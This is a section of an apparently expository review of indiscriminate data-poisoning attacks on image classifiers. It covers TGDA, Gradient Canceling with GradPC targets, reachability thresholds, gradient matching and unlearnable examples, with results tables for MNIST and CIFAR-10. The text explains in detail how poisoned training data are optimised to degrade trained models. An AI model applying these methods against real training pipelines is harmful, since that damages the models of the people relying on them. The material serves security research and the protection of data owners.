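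The step counts are harder to explain. The theory of Fiez and colleagues calls for a slow attacker and a fast trainer, as in the default, but the most damaging poisons came from the opposite arrangement, with 20 attacker steps for each trainer step. This took ten times as much computing, because attacker steps require more computation than trainer steps. Too few attacker steps in the default would not explain the result, since 20 steps each did worse than the default. Poorly tuned step sizes may partly explain the gaps of two or three tenths of a point.

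### Poisons made for a different model

To see how well poisons made on a substitute model carry over, Lu and colleagues tested every combination of their three MNIST models:

| Poisons made for | Drop in logistic regression | Drop in three-layer network | Drop in convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

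Poisons made for either of the two simpler models did little harm to the other models, while those made for the convolutional network worked on all three. The convolutional network's poisons even did more damage to logistic regression than the poisons made for it, 3.22 points against 2.79. So better poisons against logistic regression existed within the same budget. TGDA failed to find them when it targeted that model directly, even though logistic regression has a convex loss, the setting in which the formula for the total derivative is most trustworthy.

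### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation assumes that the trainer has reached a point where the gradient is zero and that the Hessian there has an inverse. The first assumption may fail because the trainer takes only 20 steps between the attacker's moves, which may not be enough to reach such a point. The second fails for a typical deep network even at a perfect minimum. For example, ResNet-18 normalises the output of its convolutional layers, so doubling all the weights in one of these layers leaves its predictions unchanged. The training loss is flat along that direction, so there is no single minimum for the weights to move to and $H^{-1}$ does not exist.

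The one-dimensional model shows how much harm this can do. Give the loss a curvature $h$, so that each point contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}h(w-z)^2$. The second derivative becomes $h$, the cross-derivative becomes $-\lambda h$, and $h$ cancels out. The formula gives $\lambda\,\ell'(w)$ whatever the curvature. But after $T$ steps of gradient descent, moving the poisons by one unit has really shifted $w$ by

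$$\left(1-(1-\eta h)^T\right)\lambda.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and 20 steps, this is 88% of $\lambda$ when $h = 1$ but only 2% when $h = 0.01$. The formula greatly overestimates what poisons can do in nearly flat directions.

Negative curvature causes a worse error. In mid-training, the loss can curve downward in some directions, and gradient descent then moves away from the stationary point instead of towards it. With $h = -1$, twenty steps shift $w$ by $-5.7\lambda$ for each unit the poisons move, but the formula gives $+\lambda$, so an attacker who trusts it moves the poisons the wrong way. The usual method of conjugate gradients also assumes that all curvatures are positive.

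A common remedy is to add a small constant $\rho$ to every curvature, replacing $H^{-1}$ with $(H + \rho I)^{-1}$. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning, does this because the Hessian of a deep network can be so close to singular that inverting it magnifies small errors. The leader then acts as if the follower were also paying a penalty for large weights. In the one-dimensional model the total derivative becomes

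$$\frac{h}{h+\rho}\,\lambda\,\ell'(w).$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, this keeps 91% of the response for $h = 1$ and 9% for $h = 0.01$, which is much closer to what 20 steps of training do. But the attacker has to choose $\rho$ well, because as $\rho$ grows, the total derivative approaches the leader's plain gradient, which is zero for a poisoner. Lu and colleagues' formula for TGDA has no such term, but they tried two related methods that change the trainer's steps instead. One, "follow the ridge", adds a correction for the attacker's latest move to keep the weights nearer to the best reply. TGDA worked better than either method in preliminary tests.

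The total derivative describes how the minimum near the attacker's copy of the model shifts, and that copy started from weights trained on clean data. The victim model starts from random weights with the poisons already present, so it may end up in a different minimum, and no repair of the inverse can fix this. Lu and colleagues note that influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example through the same inverse Hessian, have proved inaccurate for neural networks.

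The drop of 5.54 points may be due as much to the optimiser as to ResNet-18. According to Lu, the conventional wisdom around 2022 was that attacks of this kind are essentially harmless to deep networks, and he argues that this was premature. A comparison that Lu and colleagues published in 2023 supports him. TGDA had changed the weights of the MNIST convolutional network by 74% relative to the clean weights, but accuracy fell by only 1.11 points. When they overwrote the weights directly, following the gradient of the loss and using no poisons, a change of 50% lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. Some of the 74% may be harmless drift, since retraining on slightly different data can move a network's weights without making it worse. Still, much worse models clearly lie within the distance that TGDA covered. But overwriting weights is easier than steering a training run towards them, and the comparison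 does not show whether 3% of added images could bring the network to any of those models.

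## Gradient Canceling: choosing a bad model first, then the poisons that lead to it

An attacker using TGDA looks for harmful poisons without deciding in advance what model they should produce. In Gradient Canceling, the next attack by Lu and colleagues (2023), the attacker first creates target parameters by altering a clean model's weights directly until its accuracy is low. The attacker then looks for poisons that would lead a victim's training to those weights.

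Fixing the weights first removes the hardest part of the bilevel problem, which is working out how the trained weights respond to each pixel. The attacker only has to find poisons that make training stop at the chosen weights. Koh and colleagues had already done this for linear classifiers with two classes, using a method they called the KKT attack after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions that hold at an optimum. On a collection of spam and ordinary email, the KKT attack took 27 seconds to raise a classifier's test error from 3% to 17%. An attack that used the inverse Hessian took 286 minutes to do the same, even with a GPU.

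The KKT attack was hard to apply to neural networks. Koh and colleagues searched over many proportions of poisons from the two classes, which quickly becomes impractical with more classes. They also derived their target parameters from flipped labels, which have almost no effect on a network. Lu and colleagues kept the idea of choosing target parameters first, but they optimised the poisons by gradient descent and found a better source of targets.

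### GradPC: corrupting the weights directly

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, studied how much damage a small change in a trained network's weights can do. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a small change $a$ raises the loss by about $a \cdot g$. Among all changes of length $\epsilon$, the one that raises it most points along the gradient:

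$$a = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

This is a training step in the wrong direction. The method is called gradient-based parameter corruption, or GradPC.

The direction of a weight change matters a great deal, because in a space with millions of dimensions a random change is almost perpendicular to the gradient and barely affects the loss. Sun and colleagues let every weight of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 move by at most 0.001. Random changes of this size left its accuracy within 0.1 points of the original 94.3%, while changes guided by the gradient reduced it to 36.1%.

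On MNIST, Lu and colleagues found that random corruption sometimes did more damage than GradPC. When they changed the convolutional network's weights by 10% of their overall length, random corruption lowered accuracy by 27.13 points and GradPC by 0.44. At 100%, GradPC did slightly more damage. Part of the reason may be that the gradient at the clean weights is accurate only close to them. GradPC does not always find the worst model within a given distance, so there may be better targets than the ones Lu and colleagues used.

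For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the chosen corruption of the model's weights lowered accuracy by 21.69 points, from 94.95% to 73.26%. An attacker who could change the victim's weights directly would not need poisons. In Gradient Canceling, the attacker corrupts only a private copy of the model, which then serves as the target for the poisons.

### Making the gradients cancel

Let $w$ be the target parameters, $g_{\text{clean}}$ the average gradient of the training loss on the clean images at $w$, and $g_{\text{poison}}$ the average gradient on the poisons. If the victim trained on clean images alone, $g_{\text{clean}}$ would move the weights away from $w$ towards a better model. The poisons have to supply an equal and opposite gradient. With a budget $\epsilon_d$ of added images, this means

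$$g_{\text{clean}} + \epsilon_d \, g_{\text{poison}} = 0,$$

and the attacker tries to get there by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \, \lVert g_{\text{clean}} + \epsilon_d \, g_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2.$$

At a budget of 3%, the average gradient on the poisons must be about 33 times as long as the average on the clean images to cancel it exactly.

In the one-dimensional model used earlier for TGDA, the clean points are at 0 and the poisons are at $x$. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at $w = 1$. There the clean gradient is 1 and the poison gradient is $1 - x$, so the two cancel when $1 + 0.03(1 - x) = 0$, which gives $x \approx 34.3$. The attacker therefore has to put the poisons about 34 units from the clean data to move the model by one unit. When Lu and colleagues attacked a linear regression, they also found that the fewer poisons they used, the farther these lay from the clean points.

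For CIFAR-10, the attacker starts with 1,050 images drawn at random from the clean training set, along with their labels. One pass over the 35,000 clean images gives $g_{\text{clean}}$, which stays the same throughout because $w$ never changes. At each step, the attacker computes the average gradient on the current poisons and forms the sum

$$r = g_{\text{clean}} + \epsilon_d \, g_{\text{poison}},$$

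which is the part of the gradient still to be cancelled. At first $r$ is slightly longer than $g_{\text{clean}}$, since the poisons are still ordinary images and push the weights in roughly the same direction as the rest. The attacker then changes the pixels of each poison $z_j$ a little, against the gradient

$$\frac{1}{n} \, \frac{\partial^2 \ell(z_j, w)}{\partial z_j \, \partial w} \; r,$$

where $n$ is the number of clean images and $\ell(z_j, w)$ is the loss on that one poison. Lu and colleagues ran this for 1,000 epochs, with a step size that started at 0.5 and gradually shrank.

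The second derivative in this formula is the cross-derivative from TGDA. The program again computes its product with a vector, $r$, without forming the full matrix, which takes about as much work as computing an ordinary gradient. Unlike TGDA, Gradient Canceling doesn't require solving a linear system with the Hessian or continuing to train a model during the attack. If an epoch is one pass over the poisons, 1,000 epochs process about as many images as 30 epochs of training on the clean set, although each image takes more work.

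Lu and colleagues optimised only the pixels, though the method can also optimise the labels. The algorithm has an optional step that sets any out-of-range pixel to the nearest permitted value. They left this step out of their main experiments, so the poisons behind their CIFAR-10 result did not have to be valid images.

### Selecting the target parameters

A useful target is an inaccurate model that the poisons can reach. Stronger corruption gives a worse model, which usually takes more poisons to reach. Lu and colleagues therefore apply GradPC at a range of strengths and test whether poisons can reach each resulting model.

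For each candidate, they compute the transition threshold, the smallest budget at which their theory allows the gradients to cancel, and discard the candidate if its threshold exceeds the available budget. They run Gradient Canceling on the rest, each with a budget close to its threshold, and keep those for which the objective falls below a tenth of its starting value. The objective is the squared length of the remaining gradient, so that gradient can still be almost a third of its starting length. Of the candidates they keep, they choose the one with the largest accuracy drop on the validation images, without using the test images.

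At small budgets, the published experiments depart from this procedure. The CIFAR-10 target has a threshold of 1.29, so reaching it takes more poisons than there are clean images, yet Lu and colleagues used the same target for their 3% attack. According to their theory, no set of poisons that small can make the gradient vanish at that target. The attacker can only shrink the gradient and hope that the victim ends up with a model that shares some of the target's faults. Koh and colleagues had some success with this in their experiments on text, where aiming for a very bad model and falling short sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching a modestly bad one.

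### Why a vanishing gradient is not enough

If the gradients canceled exactly, training with a strictly convex loss, which Koh and colleagues assumed in deriving their attack, would end at the target from any starting point, because the gradient is zero only at the minimum. The loss of a deep network also has zero gradient at maxima and at saddle points, where it rises in some directions and falls in others. Gradient descent would stay at such a point if it started exactly there, but even a tiny disturbance would move it away. Lu and colleagues require only a zero gradient for a target to count as reachable, and note that one could add requirements on curvature or stability.

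Even if the target is a true minimum, a victim starting from random weights may end up in a different one, as with TGDA. Gradient Canceling does not ensure that the loss is lower at the target than at other minima. The target's loss is probably much higher, because a model that misclassifies a quarter of the test images is likely to get many training images wrong too, whereas a large network could memorise the 1,050 poisons and still classify the clean images correctly.

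However, the victim doesn't have to reach the exact target weights for the attack to work. Reordering the units inside a layer, together with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the network's predictions, and the gradient also vanishes at every reordered copy of the target. There may also be different models nearby with similar faults. The theory cannot predict where training will end, so measuring the damage requires retraining. Lu and colleagues used the same random seed for every attack, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much the result depends on the starting weights.

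### Gradient matching

Lu and colleagues compared their attack with gradient matching, which also involves shaping the poisons' gradient at fixed weights. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, developed it for targeted poisoning. The attacker takes a clean model and computes the gradient that would teach it to misclassify one chosen image. The attacker then makes small changes to the poisons until their average gradient points in the same direction, by minimising

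$$1 - \cos(g_{\text{goal}}, \, g_{\text{poison}}),$$

where $g_{\text{goal}}$ is the gradient for the chosen image. If the two directions stay close throughout training, the steps that fit the poisons also teach the model the attacker's mistake. The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients. Geiping and colleagues chose it because those lengths vary so much during training that no set of poisons could match them at every stage. Optimising the poisons takes about as much computing as one epoch of training, whereas by their count MetaPoison needs the equivalent of nearly 8,900.

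In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to lower accuracy on all images. Their goal gradient comes from a reversed loss on the clean training set. If the model gives probability $p$ to the correct label, the ordinary cross-entropy is $-\log p$ and the reversed loss is $-\log(1-p)$, which is small when the model is wrong. Because they were making unlearnable examples, they altered every training image. On CIFAR-10, this lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.16% to 36.83%, although no pixel changed by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

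An attacker who controls only 3% of the data has to overcome the gradient of the clean images, so the length of the poisons' gradient matters. The reversed loss is a poor guide to that length, because when $p = 0.99$ it changes 99 times as fast as the cross-entropy in response to the score of the correct class. Matching the direction alone may be enough to start moving a model away from its clean weights, where the clean gradient is small. But the clean gradient grows as the model gets worse, and poisons whose gradient has the right direction but is too short can't keep the model bad.

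Gradient matching also does not aim at any particular model. When Lu and colleagues tried both methods on a small linear regression problem, gradient matching produced a different model at every budget, while Gradient Canceling produced the chosen target each time. (With a squared loss, a few poisons can be as influential as the attacker likes if they lie far enough away.)

### Results with 3% added

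The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points. TinyImageNet is a set of 100,000 small training images. The column for overwritten weights gives the drop when the model uses the target parameters directly, without poisons or retraining.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Overwritten weights | Gradient Canceling | Gradient matching | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 70.87 | 22.97 | 3.33 | 2.79 |
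| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 20.03 | 6.10 | 2.82 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 24.78 | 9.55 | 2.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 6.01 | 5.54 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 5.53 | 4.42 |

On CIFAR-10, Gradient Canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points, to 81.22%. This drop is about two and a half times TGDA's and more than four times the budget. Gradient Canceling was also the first of these attacks to lower the accuracy of the MNIST networks by more than the budget. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) still described it as a state-of-the-art attack.

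Much of the improvement comes from the choice of target. Lu and colleagues also ran Gradient Canceling with the models that TGDA had produced at a 100% budget as targets. For the MNIST convolutional network, that target was 4.76 points less accurate than the clean model. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 4.68 points at the same budget, but by only 0.98 points at 3%. With the GradPC target, it lowered accuracy by 9.55 points at 3%, nearly ten times as much.

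The targets also complicate comparisons between models. Logistic regression has by far the largest accuracy drop in the table, which fits the claim in Lu's thesis that neural networks are significantly more robust to accuracy-degrading attacks than linear models. But its target was also far worse than the others, because Lu and colleagues corrupted its weights more strongly. Logistic regression's drop was 32% of its target's drop, compared with 30% for the three-layer network, 39% for the convolutional network and 63% for ResNet-18. By this measure, the largest networks came closest to their targets, although in theory a 3% budget was too small to reach any of the five.

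The poisons kept their correct labels, but their pixels could be darker than black or brighter than white. An ordinary image file cannot store such values, so an attacker who can only post images online for others to collect could not deliver these poisons intact. In a separate test on MNIST, Lu and colleagues clipped the poisons to the range of the clean images, which made the accuracy drops at a 3% budget roughly 40% to 50% smaller. The attack seems to lose much more strength on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by less than one point when Engstrom and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling with valid images only.

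## How the size of the budget changes the damage

Gradient Canceling needs a target that the poisons can reach. Lu and colleagues worked out how many poisons a given target requires. They found that many targets for logistic regression have a minimum budget, below which no poisons can make training settle there, while ordinary linear regression has no such minimum.

### When a target is reachable

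In their definition, target parameters $w$ are reachable if the attacker can choose permitted poisons that make the gradient of the training loss zero at $w$. If poisons make up a share $\lambda$ of the training data, this means

$$(1-\lambda)\, g_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{poison}} = 0,$$

where both gradients are averages taken at $w$. Dividing by $1-\lambda$ gives the condition that Gradient Canceling tries to meet, with the added budget $\epsilon_d$ in front of the second term. The definition ignores how hard it is to find the poisons.

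A target reachable at one budget is also reachable at every larger one. The attacker can fill the extra places with more of the same poisons and some copies of clean images, in the proportion that keeps the gradients balanced. When $\lambda = 1$, the attacker controls the whole training set and the clean gradient has no effect. Some targets may still be out of reach, because no set of permitted images has a zero gradient there.

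### The threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, computes a score $w \cdot x$ for an image $x$ and predicts the class from the score's sign. Let $t$ be the score times the correct label $y$, so $t$ is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is also confident. The loss on the image is $\log(1+e^{-t})$, and its gradient with respect to the weights is $-yx/(1+e^{t})$.

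The threshold comes from the part of this gradient that lies along $w$ itself. For one image,

$$w \cdot g(x) = \frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

This is the rate at which the loss changes when all the weights grow by the same factor. Training on the image shrinks the weights if this rate is positive and enlarges them if it is negative.

On a misclassified image, $t$ is negative, so the expression is positive and has no upper limit. On a correctly classified image, the expression is negative, with a minimum of about $-0.28$ at $t \approx 1.28$, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 78%. At larger $t$, the loss is so small that a more extreme image has less effect on the weights.

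A bad model misclassifies many clean images, so $w \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$ is usually positive and the clean data pull the weights towards zero. Only poisons that the bad model classifies correctly pull the other way, each by at most 0.28. The two pulls can balance only if $w \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$ is no more than $0.28\,\epsilon_d$. The transition threshold is therefore

$$\tau = \max\left(\frac{w \cdot g_{\text{clean}}}{0.28},\; 0\right).$$

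No budget below $\tau$ can work. If the poisons may have any pixel values, a budget of $\tau$ is also enough. The attacker puts all the poisons at a single point $x = \alpha\, g_{\text{clean}}$ with the label $+1$. When $\alpha$ is positive, their gradient points opposite to the clean gradient, and the attacker only has to choose $\alpha$ to give it the right length. If $w \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$ is positive, a suitable $\alpha$ exists as long as the budget is at least $\tau$. If the product is zero or negative, the attacker can produce any length by moving the point further out, so even a tiny budget works, but the distance needed grows roughly as $1/\epsilon_d$. Real images have a limited pixel range, which can only raise the budget an attacker needs.

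Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 200 points in four tight clusters, which logistic regression classifies perfectly. They chose targets that misclassify every point. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% when the budget was at least $\tau$, but not when it was smaller. The formula matched the results less closely on problems with more dimensions, such as telling 1s from 7s in MNIST. Lu and colleagues think this is mainly because the attack has more trouble converging on those problems.

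### Why linear regression has no threshold

Linear regression predicts a number, $w \cdot x$, and its loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - w \cdot x)^2$. The gradient on a poison is $(w \cdot x - y)\,x$. An attacker can cancel the clean gradient exactly by setting $x = g_{\text{clean}}$ and $y = w \cdot x + 1/\epsilon_d$, which makes the gradient on each poison $-g_{\text{clean}}/\epsilon_d$. With a budget of 0.1%, $y$ must be 1,000 above the target's prediction.

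In linear regression, $y$ can lie above or below the prediction, so a badly fitted point can pull the weights in either direction, as strongly as the attacker chooses. In logistic regression, a badly fitted point can only shrink the weights along $w$. Only points that the target already fits can pull the other way, and the strength of that pull is limited.

Statisticians already knew that one bad point can move a least-squares fit, or a mean, any distance. Lu and colleagues showed that the attacker can also choose exactly where the fit ends up. They also constructed a loss at the other extreme, which is zero on every correctly classified point. With that loss, no poison can enlarge the weights, so if the clean data pull a target's weights towards zero, no number of poisons can make that target reachable. The loss may not be sensible for training, but it shows how much the threshold depends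 on the loss function.

### A three-point example

Suppose the clean data are three points on a line, at $-1$, $0$ and $1$, with the labels $+$, $-$ and $+$. No single threshold separates the classes. The best logistic regression has a weight of 0 on position and a constant term of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It therefore gives every point a probability of 2/3 of being positive, which is the share of positive labels, and misclassifies the middle point.

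Now let the target be the same model with both weights doubled. All scores double and keep their signs, so the predictions don't change. But the target gives each point an 80% probability of being positive, which is more than the data support. The clean gradient at these weights is 0 for position and 0.133 for the constant term, so

$$w \cdot g_{\text{clean}} = 1.386 \times 0.133 \approx 0.185, \qquad \tau \approx \frac{0.185}{0.278} \approx 0.67.$$

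The attacker needs two poisons for three clean points. Adding two points at 0 with the label $+$ is enough, because four of the five labels are then positive, so the correct probability of a positive label is 80%.

If the attacker halves the target's weights, the target becomes the clean model again, so its threshold is zero and it needs no poisons. Yet the original and halved targets classify every point the same way. The threshold therefore depends on how confident a model is as well as on how many mistakes it makes. Confidence affects the threshold because the training loss depends on the size of the scores, whereas accuracy depends only on which class has the higher score.

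Lu and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling on this example with a budget of 0.52. It did not reach the doubled weights at any step size they tried. When they divided the target's weights by 1.1, the target's threshold fell to about 0.51 and the attack succeeded immediately.

An attacker can use the same trick on real data by aiming for a less confident version of the same bad model. The table shows what happened on MNIST when Lu and colleagues halved the weights of their target models. The drops in test accuracy are in percentage points and were measured with 3% poisons added.

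| Model | Threshold, original target | Threshold, halved weights | Drop, original target | Drop, halved weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.15 | 0.54 | 22.97 | 44.11 |
| Three-layer network | 2.48 | 1.41 | 6.10 | 9.29 |
| Convolutional network | 0.98 | 0.42 | 9.55 | 12.03 |

Halving the targets nearly doubled the damage to logistic regression without increasing the attacker's budget. The main comparison between attacks used the original targets, so it understates the damage Gradient Canceling can do on MNIST. Halving the targets might also have increased the 13.73-point accuracy drop on CIFAR-10, but the experiment covered only MNIST.

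In the same experiment, logistic regression lost 79.55 points with a budget of 100% and halved weights, although the target model was only 70.87 points worse than the clean model. Retraining must have produced a different model that was even worse than the target.

### What the threshold leaves open

The ceiling on a single poison's pull rises with the number of classes, from 0.28 for two classes to about 1.10 for ten, so the threshold that Lu and colleagues can prove for ten classes is about a quarter as large. But they quote the two-class value throughout because they found it a much better guide to their results. The threshold of 1.29 for the CIFAR-10 target is therefore a rule of thumb, and the proven minimum is about 0.33, or one poison for every three clean images.

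One of their own experiments seems to break the two-class rule. With a budget of 100%, TGDA produced a logistic regression on MNIST that was 8.97 points less accurate than the clean one. The two-class threshold for that model is 2.33, more than twice the budget that produced it. The ten-class minimum, about 0.59, is consistent with the result. The threshold also has little to do with damage. When they corrupted the weights directly, they made a much worse target, with a drop of 70.87 points, but its threshold is only 1.15.

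For a neural network, the budget must be at least the proven minimum, but a budget above it may still be too small. The minimum is derived from the last layer alone, which is a linear classifier applied to features computed by the earlier layers. To reach a target, the same poisons have to cancel the gradient in every layer at once.

A budget far below the threshold can also do a lot of damage. With 3% of added poisons, too few to reach the CIFAR-10 target under either version of the threshold, ResNet-18 lost 13.73 of a possible 21.69 points. The threshold concerns whether training can settle at one exact set of weights. With a smaller budget, training ends at different weights, and the theory gives no estimate of how accurate the resulting model will be.

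The combined gradient behaved as predicted when Lu and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST with budgets below the threshold. It stopped shrinking before it reached zero, and how close it got depended on how far the budget was below the threshold.

### Damage at 3%, 10% and 100%

The table gives the accuracy drop of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, for three attacks that Lu and colleagues ran at three budgets. Every attack adds its poisons to 35,000 clean images.

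| Budget | Poisons added | Gradient Canceling | TGDA | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,050 | 13.73 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
| 10% | 3,500 | 16.40 | 6.28 | 7.62 |
| 100% | 35,000 | 18.33 | 17.21 | 9.80 |

Gradient Canceling does most of its damage with the first 1,050 poisons. The next 2,450 lower test accuracy by another 2.67 points, and the 31,500 after that by only 1.93. At a budget of 129%, the two-class threshold, accuracy drops by 19.98 points, close to the target's 21.69.

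Some of this levelling off occurs because the experiment used the same target model at every budget, which left the attack little room to improve once it came close. An attacker with 35,000 poisons could aim for a much worse model. On the MNIST convolutional network, for example, doubling the permitted change in the weights made the target 86.15 points worse than the clean model instead of 24.78. The first column therefore shows how closely a larger budget approaches one particular bad model, and the worst damage possible at 100% could be much greater.

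On MNIST, the returns diminished later for logistic regression. The model lost 22.97 points at 3% and 63.83 at 10%, so each extra percent of poisons did about three quarters as much damage as each of the first three. At 100% it lost 67.01 points, close to the target's 70.87. The three-layer network lost 6.10, 9.77 and 12.05 points at the same three budgets, and 19.05 at its threshold of 248%.

TGDA has no fixed target, and its damage grew differently with the budget. The damage barely increased between 3% and 10%, then nearly tripled at 100%, where it almost matched Gradient Canceling's. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy more at 3% and 10%, which shows that TGDA's optimiser, not the network's robustness, limited its damage at those budgets.

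As the budget grows, the accuracy drop gets smaller relative to the budget. Gradient Canceling's drop is more than four times the budget at 3%, 1.6 times at 10%, and less than a fifth of the budget at 100%. The other two attacks' drops are already smaller than the budget at 10%.

Replacing clean images with poisons did only slightly more damage than adding poisons to the full training set. In a test on MNIST with a 3% poisoning budget, Lu and colleagues removed random clean images to make room for the poisons. Test accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.25 percentage points more than when they kept all the clean images.

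### Changing every image a little

Someone who makes unlearnable examples can alter every training image, but only slightly. The usual limit is 8 steps per pixel value on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, a change people rarely notice. No clean images remain to offset the effect of the altered ones, whereas a 100% budget of added poisons leaves the original clean images in the training set.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found a very effective way to do this without solving the bilevel problem. They trained a network on clean data and froze it. They then altered each training image in 250 small steps that raised the frozen network's loss, keeping the change to each pixel within the limit. This is the standard way to make an adversarial example, an image altered so that a trained network misclassifies it. They left the labels unchanged and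 trained new networks on the altered images.

Optimised poisons lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size lowered it only to 90.52%. The poisons also worked on other network designs, four of which scored between 6% and 11%. When the permitted change to each image was halved from 8 steps to 4, ResNet-18's accuracy was 40.14%, so the damage depends heavily on this limit.

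On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the same method worked less well, lowering accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues lowered it to 1.45% with a version that pushes all the images of one class towards the same wrong class.

Fowl and colleagues attribute this to real features of the wrong class in the altered images. If the attacker alters dogs until the frozen network classifies them as cats, but keeps the label "dog", a new network learns to associate those cat features with dogs. It then classifies ordinary cats as dogs. Their experiments give good evidence for this explanation. The new networks confused the classes that the attack had paired. They also reached 99.99% accuracy on the altered training images, but only 6.16% on the original versions of those images. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled the altered images with the frozen network's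 wrong predictions, accuracy on normal test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

### Why the effect vanishes when some images stay clean

The damage nearly disappears if the victim also has some clean images. Fowl and colleagues trained classifiers on mixtures of clean and altered CIFAR-10 images and compared the results with training on the clean images alone.

| Share of images altered | Accuracy, clean images alone (%) | Accuracy, clean and altered images (%) |
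|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.90 | 93.65 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 |
| 80% | 87.90 | 88.23 |
| 90% | 82.30 | 85.34 |

Altering 20% of the training images lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with a fully clean training set. Most of that loss would have occurred even if the victim had discarded those images. When the attacker altered 90%, training with the altered images gave higher accuracy than discarding them.

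Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, found the same pattern in eight methods for making unlearnable examples. With half the CIFAR-10 images altered, ResNet-18 scored between 88.7% and 90.6%, against about 92% on clean data. With 90% altered, it still scored between 70% and 82%. In tests of their own method, accuracy fell steeply only once the attacker had altered more than 80% of the images. Training on only the clean images gave almost the same curve, so the steep fall came from a shortage of clean images.

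They explain this with gradients. Let $\alpha$ be the share of altered images, $g_{\text{alt}}$ their average gradient and $\eta$ the step size. One small training step changes the loss on the clean images by about

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{clean}} \cdot \left[\alpha\, g_{\text{alt}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{clean}}\right].$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, their inner product is zero and the change is

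$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\, \lVert g_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2.$$

The model then learns from the clean images as if the other images were absent, only more slowly. These other images don't work for Gradient Canceling, because two gradients at right angles add up to zero only if both are zero, so training on the mixture can't stop at any model that the clean images would improve.

The assumption that altered and clean images produce gradients at right angles is only partly true. Liu and colleagues trained networks on fully altered data and compared the gradients of altered images with those of their clean originals. The cosine between them was between 0.62 and 0.73 before training, and for several methods it rose almost to 1 in the first epoch. By the tenth epoch it was close to zero for all eight methods, between −0.09 and 0.01. Many altered images therefore push the weights in much the same direction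 as clean ones early in training, which could be why they sometimes help a model that has few clean images to learn from.

Many of these methods plant a shortcut, which offers another explanation for the failure. They add a faint pattern that reveals the label, so the network learns the pattern and ignores the picture. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026), logistic regression could fit only 48% of the labels of clean CIFAR-10 images, but over 98% after any of five such methods had altered the images. Clean images have no such pattern, so a network that trains on a mixture of clean and altered images still has to learn what the objects look like.

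Shortcuts also take little time to compute. Liu and colleagues designed theirs with a linear classifier, which took 41 seconds for all of CIFAR-10, while an older method that relies on a deep network took about 15 hours. When Liu and colleagues altered every image, accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77%.

### Unlearnable examples in 2025 and 2026

Most of the early methods assumed that the victim trains a network from scratch. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested them on networks pretrained on ImageNet. After further training on clean CIFAR-10 images, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% accuracy. Error-minimising noise, which alters images to leave the network almost nothing to learn from them, reduced this to 61.82%, compared with 16.42% for a network trained from scratch. Another method reduced the pretrained network's accuracy only to 82.72%.

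Li and colleagues' own method, BAIT, lowered the pretrained network's accuracy to 14.40%. It creates a pattern for each class, trained to override the content of the picture. If the attacker puts the "ship" pattern on a dog, a network that has learned from the altered data should answer "ship". When only some of the images were altered, BAIT left accuracy slightly lower than the other methods did at every ratio, but the damage was still small. With 10% of the images altered, the network scored 83.06%, compared with 83.13% when those images were left out. With half altered, it scored 81.11%, slightly better than the 80.02% it reached on the clean half alone.

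Published results for these methods vary widely with the setup. Hapuarachchi and Xiong found that adversarial poisons, which had lowered ResNet-18's test accuracy to 6.25% in 2021, left a pretrained ResNet-50 at 76.56%. With error-minimising noise, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 30.76% in their test but 57.54% in Li and colleagues' test. Both groups used the same dataset and network design, so the difference probably comes from details of how they trained the network or made the noise.

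Low damage on mixed data partly reflects the designers' aims. They often want to protect data owners, and for that it is enough that a protected image is useless to whoever copies it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* defines success this way, as does *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), which reports that, at most mixing ratios, its method comes closest to the accuracy of training on the clean images alone. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, go further and add a hidden mark to the altered images so that authorised users with a key can tell that the data are poisoned.

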